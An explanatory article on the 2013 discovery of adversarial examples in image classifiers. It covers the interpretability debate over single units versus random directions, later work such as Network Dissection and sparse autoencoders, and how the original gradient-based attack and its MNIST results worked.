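# The Discovery of Adversarial Examples in Neural Networks

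## Image classifiers in 2013 and how researchers looked inside them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The term dates from December 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported two oddities in the neural networks that had just become the best programs for recognising objects in photographs. The seven authors worked at Google, New York University, Facebook and the University of Montreal. First, they found that a single artificial neuron seemed to carry no more meaning than a random mixture of neurons. Second, they could make a network mislabel an image it had labelled correctly by changing the image so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference, and many of the altered images were also mislabelled by other networks. Both results went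 against common assumptions. Researchers had spent several years interpreting networks neuron by neuron, and they expected a network that labelled new photographs accurately to keep doing so after a barely visible change, since such a change does not turn one object into another.

### From pixels to a label

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers, one per pixel. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528, because each pixel needs separate values for red, green and blue. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns one label from a fixed set. A neural network classifier first computes a score for every possible label. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of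 all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "dog", "cat" and "car" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier returns "dog".

Layers of units compute the scores. A unit is an artificial neuron that multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant), and passes the total through a fixed function. The result is called the unit's activation. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used the function max(0, x) in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). This function keeps a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a unit receives 0.5, 0 and 2 from three units in the layer below, with weights of 1, −3 and 0.5. Its total is 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5, so its activation is also 1.5. If the last weight were −0.5 instead, the total would be −0.5 and the activation would be 0. Units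 in the first layer receive the pixels, and units in each later layer receive activations from the layer below.

Krizhevsky's network, now called AlexNet, is convolutional. In five of its eight layers, each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and units at different positions share one set of weights, so the layer applies the same pattern detector, or filter, across the whole picture. The activations of one filter at all its positions make up a feature map. Krizhevsky and colleagues counted 253,440 units in the first layer. The last two layers before the output have 4,096 units each, and the output layer has 1,000, one for each label. The whole network has about 650,000 units and 60 million adjustable weights.

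Training sets the weights of an image classifier, of which AlexNet has 60 million. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the usual procedure for a similar network. Zeiler and Fergus show the network labelled images and compute a loss, a number that is small when the network gives the true label a high probability. The common cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. In the example above, it is 0.41 if the picture shows a dog and 2.41 if it shows a car. The backpropagation algorithm then applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output back, to find the rate at which the loss would change if any one weight rose slightly. The list of these rates is called a gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more images.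 Zeiler and Fergus used batches of 128 images and went through their 1.3 million training images 70 times, which took about twelve days on one graphics card.

A network could reach a low loss on its training images by memorising them, so researchers judge it by its test error, the share of wrong answers it gives on images kept out of training. A low test error is good evidence that the network generalises, meaning it handles new images of the same sort, but much weaker evidence about other sorts of images. The test photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs, and together they cover a tiny part of all possible lists of 150,528 numbers.

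### The gradient with respect to the pixels

The chain rule applies to any number that enters the calculation, including pixel values as well as weights. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), from the same month as the paper on adversarial examples, describes a method that changes the image and keeps the trained weights fixed, instead of changing the weights as in training. Backpropagation then gives the input gradient, which lists how fast a score (or the loss) would change if each pixel value rose slightly.

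A linear classifier gives a simple example. Suppose it scores "dog" on a three-pixel picture as 2p₁ − p₂ + 0.5p₃, where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the pixel values. The input gradient is (2, −1, 0.5) for every picture. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, and lowering the second by 0.01 raises it by another 0.01. In a deep network, the input gradient differs from picture to picture, and it predicts the score well only for small changes, because the network is close to linear only near the picture where the gradient is computed. Simonyan and colleagues used the input gradient to make what they called saliency maps. They displayed the absolute values of its entries as an image, reasoning that the pixels with the largest values "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". They expected these pixels to lie on the object, and they used the maps to locate objects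 in photographs. Each map needed only one backward pass through the network.

### AlexNet and the ImageNet contest

All of these ingredients existed before 2012, but that year the networks worked much better. The ImageNet contest asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with about 1.2 million labelled images for training. Each program could offer five labels per photograph, and an error meant that the true label was not among them. In the official results (ImageNet, 2012), AlexNet, entered under the team name SuperVision, had an error of 15.3 per cent, and the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo, had 26.2 per cent. AlexNet's best entry used extra training images, but the entry trained only on the supplied ones still had an error of 16.4 per cent, so the extra data explain little of the gap. The next two teams were less than one percentage point behind Tokyo. All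 three teams relied on image features that people had designed, such as summaries of the colours or edge directions in a patch, while AlexNet learned its features from raw pixel values, starting with random weights.

Many vision researchers had not expected this. In the prologue to a later reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the winners recall that a leading conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, and his collaborators on the grounds that a neural network gives no insight into how to design a vision system. This is the winners' own account of the dispute, but the contest results leave little doubt about the size of the improvement.

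The jump in accuracy matters for the adversarial finding because an error is surprising only in a system that is usually right. When the best program misses the true label in a quarter of photographs, even with five guesses, one more strange mistake hardly needs explaining. AlexNet's first choice was still wrong on 37.5 per cent of the test images from the 2010 contest. But the best error rate on MNIST digits was already below 0.3 per cent, close to human performance, and by 2013 it was reasonable to think that such networks had learned something real about how objects look. If one of them classified a photograph correctly and then failed on another that looked the same to a person, something was wrong with that view.

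### Looking inside the networks

In November 2013, Zeiler and Fergus complained that there was still "little insight" into how the networks performed so well, which left researchers to design better ones by trial and error. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, a 2018 survey, divides the tools for studying the networks into those that search a set of existing images and those that use only the network's weights.

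The simplest way to find out what a unit detects is to run many images through the network, keep the few that activate the unit most, and look at what they have in common. If they all show white flowers, the researcher concludes that the unit detects white flowers. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) points out that it is unclear how many images to keep, and that only part of each image may excite the unit, with no easy way to tell which part.

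To see what a feature map responded to, Zeiler and Fergus took its nine strongest activations across 50,000 validation images and traced each one back to the pixels. They set all other activations in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations in reverse, layer by layer, to produce a picture of the pattern that caused the activation. (Simonyan and colleagues showed that this is nearly the same as calculating the input gradient of the chosen unit; the two differ in how they treat the max(0, x) step.) In one case the nine image patches seemed to have nothing in common, but the reconstructions showed the grass in the background of each. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges in the second layer, textures such as mesh in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in varied poses in the fifth. They also used the method to find flaws in AlexNet's first two layers,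 and a network with smaller, more closely spaced filters in the first layer did better on ImageNet.

They also tested the network's answers directly, by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the probability of the correct label at each position. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, that probability dropped sharply, and if a nearby ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In another test they gradually shifted, enlarged and rotated five images. Small shifts changed the first layer's activations a great deal and the top layer's much less. The network's output was stable under shifting and scaling, but generally not under rotation. In 2013 this was encouraging evidence that these networks tolerated small changes. However, the experimenters had tested only changes they chose in advance, and had not chosen any because the network was sensitive to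 them.

The other kind of tool builds an image from scratch. Erhan and colleagues called their version activation maximization. In symbols, they looked for the input x that makes h(x) as large as possible while the overall size of x stays fixed, where h(x) is the total input to the chosen unit, before the final function. The steps are these:

1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Compute the gradient of h with respect to the pixels.
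3. Move the image a small step along that gradient, and rescale it to the average size of the training images.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when h hardly rises any more.

They tried this on two older types of network, trained on handwritten digits and on small patches of natural scenes. The procedure can settle on a different pattern depending on where it starts, so they ran it from nine random images for each unit. To their surprise, most of the nine led to roughly the same pattern, and many of the patterns for third-layer units looked interpretable. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units and found that it mostly activated the unit it was made for. This is decent evidence that the units differ from one another, but it doesn't show whether single units are better to look at than mixtures of several units, because the check compared single units only with each other.

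Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to the label scores of a network similar to AlexNet. Starting from a blank image, they searched for the image I that maximises S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S is the score for a label such as "dog" and the second term, with weight λ, penalises large pixel values. They used the raw score rather than the softmax probability because an image can also raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the scores of all the other labels, and images made that way looked less clear. The resulting images showed several aspects of a class jumbled together.

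All of these methods end with a person looking at pictures and saying what they show. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* counts this as a major limitation, since that person typically helped develop the method. Erhan and Fergus were two of the seven researchers who wrote the 2013 paper that cast doubt on interpreting units one at a time.

### How large is a small change?

Defenders of deep networks had claimed that the many layers let a network generalise far from its training images, for instance to the same object from a new angle, even though the two images can differ greatly in pixel values. This claim assumed that networks were also stable near their training images, so that after a small enough change to a training image, the network would still give the correct label a high probability. Szegedy and colleagues set out this assumption before arguing against it.

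Testing this requires a measure of "small". A perturbation is the change added to an input, pixel by pixel for an image. For example, if a three-pixel picture has values 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and they are changed to 0.23, 0.50 and 0.86, the perturbation is (+0.03, 0, −0.04). The root mean square change is the square root of the average of the squared changes. Here the squares are 0.0009, 0 and 0.0016, their average is about 0.00083, and the square root of that is about 0.029. Szegedy and colleagues call this quantity the distortion. Their search procedure uses the square root of the sum of the squares instead, which is 0.05 here and equals the distortion times the square root of the number of pixel values.

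Another measure is the largest change to any one pixel, which is 0.04 in this case. Perturbations with the same root mean square can differ in their largest change. A perturbation of (0.05, 0, 0) also has a root mean square of 0.029, but its largest change is 0.05. If every pixel changes by 0.029, both measures equal 0.029. A limit of 0.03 on the change to any pixel would allow only the last of these three perturbations, while a limit of 0.03 on the root mean square would allow all three. Neither measure exactly matches what people notice. A slight brightening of a whole photograph and a scatter of faint specks can have the same root mean square but look quite different.

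## Whether single units carry meaning

Most methods for looking inside a network examined one unit at a time. In the first half of their 2013 paper, Szegedy and colleagues questioned this focus on single units. They found that the images that most activated a random mixture of units seemed to share a theme, just as the top images for a single unit did. They concluded that meaning lies in a layer's activations as a whole. Later measurements only partly support this conclusion. Mixtures of units can carry meaning, but single units match recognisable concepts much more often than random mixtures do.

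### Two searches through the same images

For a layer with n units, φ(x) is the list of the units' activations when the input is image x. A direction v is a list of n weights, one per unit. The activation along v is the dot product ⟨φ(x), v⟩, which multiplies each unit's activation by its weight and adds up the results. If three units have activations of 3, 0 and 1, and v is (0.2, 0.9, −0.4), the activation along v is 0.6 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.2. The activation of a single unit i is the special case ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, where eᵢ is the direction with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else.

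Szegedy and colleagues ran the same search for both. From a set I of images that the network had not seen in training, they picked the images that came closest to

- x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, for a single unit i, and
- x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), v⟩, for a random direction v,

where "arg max" means the image x in I that makes the expression largest.

They did this first with a convolutional network trained on MNIST, searching the MNIST test digits, and then with AlexNet, searching ImageNet's validation photographs. For each network, they printed captioned rows of top images for four units and four random directions. The MNIST captions described one unit as "sensitive to" a diagonal straight stroke and one random direction as sensitive to a loop at the lower left. The AlexNet captions listed white flowers for one unit and postures for another, and white dogs for one direction and dogs with brown heads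 for another.

The researchers judged the rows only by eye. They did not score how well each row fitted its caption, count how many units or directions produced a clear theme, or show the rows to people who didn't know which kind they were looking at. Some captions for both units and directions also allowed alternatives, and almost any handful of digits will fit a caption like that. One MNIST unit was captioned as sensitive to an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and one direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one.

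### The argument and its premises

The reasoning in this half of the paper comes down to three steps:

1. Inspecting units one by one makes sense only if the units form a special basis, meaning that they line up with meaningful features better than other directions do.
2. The images that most activate a random direction look as meaningful as the images that most activate a unit.
3. So the units do not form a special basis, and the meaning lies in the whole space of activations.

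A basis is a set of n directions that together can describe every possible list of activations. The units provide one basis, and rotating all of them together gives another. Nobody can examine every direction in a layer with thousands of units, so researchers have to choose some. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) describes choosing a basis and visualising points along each of its directions as a practical way to explain a layer, but argues that the units are a poor choice of basis.

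The opening premise is somewhat too strong, because a researcher who finds that a unit responds to white flowers has learned something true about the network even if random directions would have been equally informative. In that case, though, the researcher would have no reason to start with units. One theoretical reason to expect units to be special is that the function max(0, x) acts on each unit separately, so training does not treat all directions alike. But the next layer takes weighted sums of activations, so it can use a mixture of units as easily as a single unit.

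The second premise, a claim about what people see, is the most vulnerable part of the argument. Suppose a trained layer gives similar activations to similar photographs, so that white dogs lie close together in the space of activations. Two images that lie close together have nearly the same activation along every direction. If one white dog has the highest activation along a random direction v, other white dogs will tend to have high activations too, and the row of top images will make v look like a white-dog detector. This would happen whether or not the individual units were special. A row of similar images therefore shows that the layer groups images sensibly, but provides little evidence about which directions the network uses.

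The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. If units and random directions look equally meaningful, both might carry meaning, or neither might. Szegedy and colleagues cited some independent support for the first reading from work by Mikolov and colleagues on word representations, in which directions in the space of activations encode relations and analogies between words. However, those were particular directions already found to be meaningful, not random ones. Many directions could carry meaning while a random one almost never does. In a layer of 4,096 units, the typical cosine between a random direction and any given one is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so the two are nearly at right angles.

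### What people see in random collections

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, presented the paper to a reading group there in November 2014. In his slides, which he posted in 2019 as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, he objected that people are very good at finding features that link random objects. He thought this weakened both the older claims about units and the new critique. A person who sees white flowers in a unit's row of images and white dogs in a direction's row may be reading a theme into both.

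As evidence, Shalizi cited *Human Rademacher Complexity* (Zhu, Rogers and Gibson, 2009), which measured how readily people learn patterns in pure noise. Eighty students each got a sheet of 5, 10, 20 or 40 items, either English words or computer-generated shapes, with a random label of A or B beside each item. The students did not know the labels were random. They studied the sheet for three minutes, did some sums to clear their memory, and then sorted the same items without the labels. With five items, nine out of ten students in both the word and shape groups reported a rule that did not exist. One thought the labels depended on whether a word contained the letter T, and another sorted words by whether they had to do with motel service. With 40 items, about half the students suspected that the labels were random.

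The experiment supports Shalizi's worry only indirectly. He described it as a study of random word lists, but the students were looking for a rule that separated two groups, whereas a person studying a unit's top images is looking for a theme in one group. Still, the students invented rules more easily for small sets, and a printed row of images is closer to five items than to 40. For the larger sets, they also learned random labels better for words, which they knew a lot about, than for unfamiliar shapes. Photographs of flowers and dogs are probably more like the words.

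Shalizi also asked how much meaning people would read into a random collection of images of the same size, which was the missing control. A proper test would mix rows of top images for units, rows of top images for random directions and rows of images drawn at random. Raters who did not know the source of each row would then judge whether its images had something in common. If the random rows did as well as the others, the method would be measuring the raters' imagination. If units and random directions scored equally, and both did clearly better than the random rows, the 2013 claim would stand. A stricter version would give each proposed theme to a second group of raters and ask them to predict which new images activate the unit. A vague theme with an "or" in it would score poorly because raters using it would make wrong predictions.

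At the same meeting, the statistician Ryan Tibshirani suggested that the images for single units might be more "prototypical" than those for random directions. Checking only whether a row of images has a theme would not reveal such a difference.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the judgement by eye with a score. They assembled a dataset called Broden, with labels for 1,197 visual concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. People had supplied the labels, except for the colour names, which a program assigned automatically. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels, so it is possible to check whether a unit responds in the part of the image where the concept appears. Here "unit" means a whole convolutional filter with its feature map. The scoring works as follows:

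1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the image and mark the regions above the threshold.
4. For each concept, divide the number of pixels in both the marked region and the concept's region by the number in at least one of them, with both numbers added up over the whole dataset.

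Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area that a unit's regions share with a concept's regions, divided by the total area the two cover. If a unit's regions cover 100 pixels, the regions labelled "lamp" cover 300, and 80 pixels are in both, the IoU is 80/320 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This cut-off is lenient, but they report that other thresholds gave the same ranking of networks. A layer's score is the number of different concepts for which it has at least one detector.

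To check the labels, they asked online workers whether each label described the image patches that most activated a unit. For units in AlexNet's fifth layer that people had already found interpretable, the workers accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The automatic score is therefore a reasonable guide to what people see in the fifth layer but a poor one in the first.

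Bau and colleagues then tested the 2013 claim directly. If meaningful concepts appear along most directions, replacing the units with a random set of directions should leave the number of detectors about the same. They took the 256 units of the fifth layer in an AlexNet trained to recognise places and applied a random rotation to their activations, so that each new direction was a mixture of all the units. The rotation loses no information, because a network that undoes it before the next layer gives exactly the same answers. But the number of different concepts with a detector dropped by 80 per cent. With partial rotations, it fell steadily as the rotation increased.

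This is strong evidence against the claim that units are no better than random directions, because the two bases contain the same information and the score involves no judgement about which rows look meaningful. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and the count dropped in both. They also retrained the layers above the rotated activations from scratch to test whether a network could learn from them. Accuracy reached 51.7 per cent with the rotation and 51.9 per cent without it, so the network could use the rotated concepts about as well, even though people had more difficulty finding them.

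One of their observations helps explain the 2013 result. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most activated a rotated direction looked very consistent, yet the direction scored lower than the single unit over the whole dataset. The top few images can share a theme even if the direction responds to many other things slightly further down the ranking, which someone looking only at the top images would miss.

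The 80 per cent figure refers to the number of different concepts, and that number would also fall if many rotated directions matched the same few concepts. A direction that matches something people would recognise, but for which Broden has no label, counts as meaningless. The measurement also concerns a convolutional layer, where concepts have a position in the image, while the 2013 paper stated its claim for the last feature layer. None of this makes it likely that the two bases are equal, but the size of the gap could be different in other layers or with other measures.

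The remaining fifth shows that random directions still matched some concepts. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) similarly found in *Feature Visualization* that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units do. They gave no numbers and chose their examples by hand, so this is the informed impression of people who had looked at many units.

Training does not always align concepts with units to the same degree. Bau and colleagues found far fewer detectors in an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training, than in one without it. The network with batch normalisation was slightly more accurate (50.5 against 50.0 per cent). They suspected that the rescaling lets training rotate the axes more easily. If so, how closely single units match concepts depends partly on how engineers train the network.

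### Removing units one at a time

A unit can match a concept without affecting the network's answers. Researchers test for an effect by ablation, which means disabling a unit and measuring what changes. Morcos and colleagues did this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018) and found that units that respond mainly to one class matter no more to overall accuracy than other units do. They warned that studying such selective units might be misleading.

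Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that result but found that removing a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. They set the weights of one unit at a time to zero and measured accuracy separately for each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Such losses barely change overall accuracy because it is averaged over 365 classes, so a 23-point drop in one class lowers it by only about 0.06 points.

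For more than half of the fifth-layer units, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. But the largest of 365 drops will be fairly big partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class, so the comparison with random directions is more informative. Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer, set one rotated coordinate to zero, and rotated back, which removes a random direction instead of a unit. The largest class losses were clearly greater for units, but the difference in overall accuracy was tiny. Units therefore differ from random directions in their effect on classification as well as in what they match, and for most units that effect is concentrated in a few classes.

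No class depended on a single unit, however. When the researchers removed the units most important to a class one by one, accuracy on that class fell by an average of about 28 points after five units and more than 40 after ten. Removing the same number of randomly chosen units made almost no difference. The information about a class is concentrated in a small group of units, which is closer to one unit per concept than to an even spread over the whole layer.

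Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units. Adding it to the fifth layer, with half of the layer's filters switched off in each batch, greatly reduced the damage from removing any one unit and also reduced the number of units that matched a concept. This makes sense because a network that cannot rely on any given unit during training has to store the same information in several places.

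By 2018, the claim that single units are no more meaningful than random directions no longer looked tenable for the image classifiers researchers had measured. The evidence better supported the other part of the 2013 claim, that meaning can lie in directions that combine several units. Olah and colleagues showed that adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit gave a direction that responds to black-and-white mosaics. They also found units with no single meaning, including one that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Later layers must use other units to determine which of these is present.

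### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation for such mixed units is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units, so that features share units and interfere with one another. Suppose a layer has two units and must store three features. It can assign the features to directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and applying max(0, x) sets the negative values to zero, so the next layer recovers the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features appear together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the same steps give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength. The method therefore works well as long as features rarely occur together.

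Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained very small networks to squeeze five features into two units and then reconstruct them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was rare, it stored all five, in directions that pointed to the corners of a pentagon. Features in real images are also rare in this sense, since most photographs contain no lamp and no waterfall. But a toy network with known features can only show that superposition is possible, and in a large network nobody has a list of the true features to check against. (Some researchers also suspect superposition of contributing to adversarial examples.)

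An experiment in *Network Dissection* is consistent with superposition. When Bau and colleagues tripled the width of AlexNet's fifth layer from 256 to 768 units (and simplified the layers above it), the layer had detectors for many more concepts, although accuracy hardly changed. Superposition could explain this, because fewer features have to share units in a wider layer. But a wider layer also has more units that could match a concept, and widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts, so the experiment is inconclusive.

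If features are directions, and there are more of them than units, no rotation of the units will find them all. Researchers therefore began to learn the directions from data using sparse autoencoders, which are small second networks trained on the activations of the first. From a layer's activations a, a sparse autoencoder computes a longer list f = max(0, Wa + b), with one entry for each candidate feature, and rebuilds the activations as â = Df + c. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise ‖a − â‖² + λΣfⱼ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second pushes most entries of f to zero, so that only a few features are used to represent each input. Each column of D is a direction in the original layer. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used this method to split a layer of 512 units in a small language model into more than 4,000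 features, many of which responded to one recognisable thing, such as Hebrew text or DNA sequences.

The same approach works on images. Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, scored each unit and each learned feature by how similar the images that activate it are to one another. The learned features scored considerably higher than the original units, and a large study with human raters supported the score. So learned directions can do better than units, which in turn do better than random directions. The 2013 paper could not have found the advantage of learned directions because it compared only units and random directions.

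It is less clear whether the learned directions are the network's own features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same layer of a language model from different random starting weights. In one large case, the autoencoders shared only about 30 per cent of their features. If the method uncovered a fixed list of features, the overlap should be much higher.

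In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran a control similar to the one Shalizi had wanted. They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, and had an automated system describe the resulting features and test the descriptions. The features scored about as well as those from trained models. One possible reason is that even a random network passes the structure of text on to its activations. A feature that people or programs can easily describe may therefore reflect the data more than anything the network has learned. The same caution applies to a row of images that all show white flowers.

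## The small changes that flip a classifier's answer

The second half of the 2013 paper depends much less on how people interpret pictures, because anyone can check whether a network labels an image correctly and measure how much the image was changed. Szegedy and colleagues reported that, for every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a hard-to-see change that made the network mislabel the image. Random changes of the same size rarely had this effect. Networks trained on different data also mislabeled some of the altered images, though much less often than the network under attack did.

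### The assumption about nearby images

The paper challenged the assumption that a network is stable near each training image x. This means there is a radius ε such that the network gives the correct label a high probability for every input x + r, where the perturbation r is shorter than ε. Many kernel methods, an older family of classifiers that compare a new input with stored training examples, are smooth in this way by design. Researchers had mostly assumed that neural networks were too.

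A network's scores vary continuously with the pixel values, so if "dog" leads "cat" by some margin, a small enough change to the image cannot close the gap. Any image on which the correct label has a clear lead therefore has some radius within which no change flips the answer. In practice, it matters whether that radius covers all the changes that a person would overlook.

Ordinary testing could not show whether a slight change to an image would flip a classifier's answer. Two different photographs usually differ far more, pixel by pixel, than a photograph and a slightly altered copy of it, so a low test error is little evidence of how the classifier handles such copies. Adding random noise does produce them, but each noisy copy tests only one direction of change out of an enormous number. Szegedy and colleagues used the network's gradient to search for the worst direction.

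### Finding the nearest image with a wrong label

Let f(x) be the label that the network gives to image x, whose m pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The attacker picks a wrong label l and looks for the perturbation r that solves this problem:

- minimise ‖r‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared changes,
- subject to f(x + r) = l, so that the network gives the altered image the chosen label,
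- and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ, so that every pixel stays between black and white.

The three-pixel linear classifier from earlier, with a "dog" score of 2p₁ − p₂ + 0.5p₃, illustrates what a solution looks like. Suppose it answers "dog" when the score is above zero and "cat" otherwise. The image (0.20, 0.50, 0.90) scores 0.35. The smallest change that brings the score to zero points directly opposite the input gradient (2, −1, 0.5), whose squared length is 5.25. So r = −(0.35/5.25) × (2, −1, 0.5), or about (−0.13, +0.07, −0.03). The altered image scores zero, so the classifier answers "cat".

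In a deep network the gradient differs from point to point, and finding the exact minimum is hard. The researchers therefore solved a penalty version of the problem, which replaces the strict demand for label l with a loss that is small when the network gives l a high probability:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

The constant c sets the price of changing the image. The search goes as follows:

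1. Choose an image, a wrong label and a value of c.
2. Use backpropagation to compute the gradient of the total with respect to the pixels.
3. Change the pixels so that the total falls, keeping every value between 0 and 1. A standard optimisation method called L-BFGS chooses each step. It uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope itself is changing, so it usually needs fewer steps than plain gradient descent.
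4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total hardly falls any more.
5. Check the label. If it is l, raise c so that the next search favours a smaller perturbation. If not, lower c. Continue until c is close to the point where the search only just succeeds.

The last step needs the largest c that still works, because c multiplies the size of the perturbation, although the paper describes it as a search for the minimum c. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, put the constant on the loss instead, where the smallest workable value is the right one. Their pseudocode doubles the constant until the attack succeeds, then repeatedly halves the interval between a value that fails and one that works. They also point out that the attack solves for pixel values, at most about 147,000 in their experiments, whereas training a large network adjusts many millions of weights.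 A method like L-BFGS is therefore practical.

The distortions in the paper are upper limits on the distance to the nearest wrong answer, which makes the result stronger. The penalty method would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single dip. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the search returns an image near x with label l, but an even nearer one may exist. The search also looks for one particular wrong label, such as "ostrich", and an image with a different wrong label may be closer.

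The method resembles the activation maximization of Erhan and colleagues, but it starts from a correctly labelled image instead of random pixels and penalizes distance from that image. It requires the network's weights because backpropagation uses them.

### Photographs and digits

For AlexNet, the researchers chose the label "ostrich, Struthio camelus". The paper shows photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly next to altered copies that it labelled as ostriches, with the differences magnified ten times. The researchers picked the photographs at random and left none out. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 levels on the 0 to 255 scale that image files usually use for pixel values. Few people would notice this in a photograph, although the researchers judged it by eye and did not test viewers.

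They also attacked QuocNet, a network that had learned its features from ten million unlabelled images from YouTube. They trained a classifier on those features to tell cars from everything else, then altered pictures of cars until the classifier no longer recognised them. They printed examples for this network but no error rates, so the results show that the attack can work but not how often it does.

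For their more careful measurements, Szegedy and colleagues trained six classifiers on handwritten digits from MNIST, then altered the training digits for each classifier until it got every one wrong. Three were linear, with no layers between the pixels and the scores, and differed only in how strongly training penalised large weights. Two were small networks with two hidden layers, and one applied a linear classifier to features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild its input.

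| Classifier | Test error on ordinary digits | Average distortion at 0% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, medium penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two layers of 100 units | 1.6% | 0.058 |
| Two layers of 200 units | 1.5% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 |

A distortion of 0.06 is about 15 brightness levels, nine times the figure for AlexNet. Tabacof and Valle also found that the changes to digits were larger and easier to see than those to photographs. Much of the gap comes from image size. The total length of the perturbation, ‖r‖₂, is about 1.7 for the digits and 2.5 for a photograph, but the photograph's perturbation is spread over 150,528 values, 192 times as many as in a digit.

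Random noise was far less harmful. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, larger than the adversarial distortion for either two-layer network, caused no errors in those networks on the training digits. Noise of 0.3 caused error rates of 5 and 4.3 per cent. One figure shows digits made hardly readable by noise with a standard deviation of 1, on which accuracy was still 51 per cent. The same figure shows easily readable digits, with adversarial distortions of about 0.06, on which accuracy was zero.

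Noise that strong pushes many pixels past black or white. If the researchers cut those values off to keep the image valid, the actual distortion would be about 0.5 for a digit made of nearly pure black and white, still about eight times the adversarial distortion. The damage therefore depends much more on the direction of the change than on its size.

The results for linear classifiers show that depth is not the whole cause. The linear classifier with the weak penalty failed at about the same distortion as the two-layer networks. A stronger penalty made the attack harder, but the resulting classifier misread a fifth of ordinary digits. Cosma Shalizi asked in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* what adversarial examples would look like for other kinds of classifier, and the linear rows of this table are a partial answer. *Explaining and Harnessing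 Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) noted that many readers still took the finding to be a flaw of deep networks in particular, and argued that the cause was that networks behave too much like linear classifiers.

The 2013 paper gave no adversarial error rates on MNIST for convolutional networks, the type that mattered most in practice. Gu and Rigazio reported them in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014). Their convolutional network misclassified 0.9 per cent of ordinary test digits and 100 per cent of the altered ones, at an average distortion of 0.095. To save time, they used a single value of c for all images, so some of their perturbations were probably larger than necessary.

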